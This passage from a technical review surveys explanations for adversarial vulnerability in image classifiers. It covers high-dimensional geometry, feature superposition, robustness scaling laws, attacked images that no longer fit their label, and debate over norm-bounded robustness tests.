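Also in 2018, Shafahi and colleagues proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable when the images of a class are spread widely enough. The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional space. For any region that contains half of all possible images of CIFAR-10's size, at least 99% of all images lie within an L2 distance of 1 from that region, although two random images are typically about 23 apart. If a classifier assigns at most half of the space to a class, and the class's images are spread fairly evenly over the space, then nearly all of those images are either misclassified or close to an image that the classifier assigns to another class.

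The theorem gives a useful limit only when images are spread far more evenly than photographs are. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that the CIFAR-10 images of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions out of 3,072.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find it. They proved that no efficient algorithm can find it by learning only from averages over the data, as most practical training methods do. An accurate but fragile classifier is easy to learn for the same task. Their proof shows that limits on computation, as well as a shortage of data, can prevent robust learning, but the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard for the same reason.

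Salvatore and colleagues argue for a geometric explanation, in which each class in an ordinary network fills almost the whole space of images, so every image is close to every class. They started from images of random noise, followed the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident of a class, and measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 dimensions. Across 18 networks, those with fewer dimensions tended to have higher robust accuracy, and the most robust had about 250. Some of the images began to look like horses, dogs or deer, but only for the most robust networks.

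The correlation is clear, but the method may produce part of it. Random noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and a tiny change to it is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the resulting images keep nearly all of the noise's variety. The high dimension may therefore be a result of the fragility as much as its cause. Robust networks are also generally less confident, so their images must change more to reach the 90% threshold.

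### Features that share directions

Another recent explanation starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative and a rectified linear unit sets them to zero, so nothing is lost. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the layer's output is the same as when none is active. Such combinations may be rare in ordinary inputs, but an attacker can search for them.

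Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks where they knew every feature. All 1,000 attacks failed when each class had its own dimension, but attacks succeeded when classes had to share dimensions. PGD's perturbations then closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Similar feature arrangements could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Between networks with the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% between networks with unrelated arrangements.

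The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues made a vision transformer represent CIFAR-10's ten classes in two dimensions. The overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would change the scores of the uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Networks with plenty of dimensions are also easy to fool, so overlap between classes in the last layer cannot be the main cause of their vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

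Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition could be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. In their toy networks, increasing superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a real image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in robust networks, which fits the theory, but this might only be because robust networks have smoother or simpler activity. A direct test would have to change the amount of superposition in a real network and then attack the network, and they had no method for making that change.

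### Scaling laws and the plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues approached the gap from the other direction, by asking how far the best current method could go with more resources. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

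N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by how closely their statistics match those of real ones. The fitted formula predicted the losses for two image generators left out of the fit.

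With good synthetic images, the best use of extra compute is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. A developer who wants a model that needs less compute to run can use a network half the optimal size and reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute.

In the long run, robust accuracy at 8/255 is predicted to level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics cards. Training the model that reached 73.71% robust accuracy took a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

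An extrapolation this long can easily be far off, and the fit covers only one family of networks trained in one way. Wu and colleagues' transformer has already surpassed the best WideResNet. The scaling laws are good evidence that scaling up the current method is impractical, but we can infer little from them about what a different method could achieve. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves call for better algorithms and architectures.

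### Images that no longer fit their label

One possible reason robust accuracy plateaus below 100% is that an attack within the budget can sometimes change what the picture shows, whatever the network. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if two of the four chose the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

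By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model. The rest were too ambiguous to label. The three people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so the original images were not the main problem.

| Test images | Best model | Average person |
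|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| 9,273 valid images | 79.49% | 96.46% |

The figures in the second column are probably a little too high because they assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right. The raters also belonged to the research team, and three people are too few for a precise estimate. The close match between their 90.46% and the predicted plateau may be a coincidence.

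Invalid images account for about 7 of the model's 26 percentage points of error. At least some people can still recognise the other 1,902 images that the model misclassifies. An attack on a strongly defended network has to change things that people notice, whereas an undefended network fails long before the perturbation changes what the image shows. Invalid images therefore make up a larger share of the errors as defences improve, and a robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 is no longer a sensible target.

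### Is a norm bound the right test?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe resistance to norm-bounded perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It is necessary because a model that fails after a change nobody would notice is not robust. The invalid images are an exception, since a model should not have to keep its answer when the object itself has changed. A test at 8/255 would be more meaningful if it left those images out, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose.

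Robustness within a norm bound is not sufficient because attackers do not have to stay within the bound. They can rotate a picture, crop it or cover part of it with a printed patch. A patch may change only a few pixels, but it changes them by far more than 8/255, a common per-pixel limit. Engstrom and colleagues also say that norm-bounded changes are a very small subset of those a model should withstand.

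Zimmerli and colleagues tested changes outside the norm bound by laying coloured geometric patterns over photographs and asking six people to sort the images into ten classes. With unlimited time, the people averaged above 93% accuracy even with the most opaque pattern. Most of the image models tested were much less accurate even with the faintest pattern. Training a ResNet-50 on some of the patterns protected it against new shapes but not new colours. Its robustness was narrow, like that of a network trained under one norm, so replacing the norm bound with another fixed set of changes would not solve the problem.

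A norm bound also has the practical advantage of defining exactly what the attacker may do, so two teams can attack the same model and compare their results, and a computer can use gradients to search for the worst case. Rando and colleagues expect progress to be even harder to achieve and measure for attacks meant to make language models produce harmful text. These attacks have no agreed limit on the attacker or formal definition of success, and people often find better ones than optimisers do.

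They also say that robustness to norm-bounded perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. The CIFAR-10 results support this. Even with the invalid images excluded, Bartoldson and colleagues' model under attack misclassifies one in five small pictures from ten classes, and the attacker has to stay within a limit that a real attacker could ignore. Still, the error rate of the best models under the strongest known attacks within this norm bound has fallen from 56% to about 25% since 2018. Researchers can make this comparison because the norm bound is fixed.
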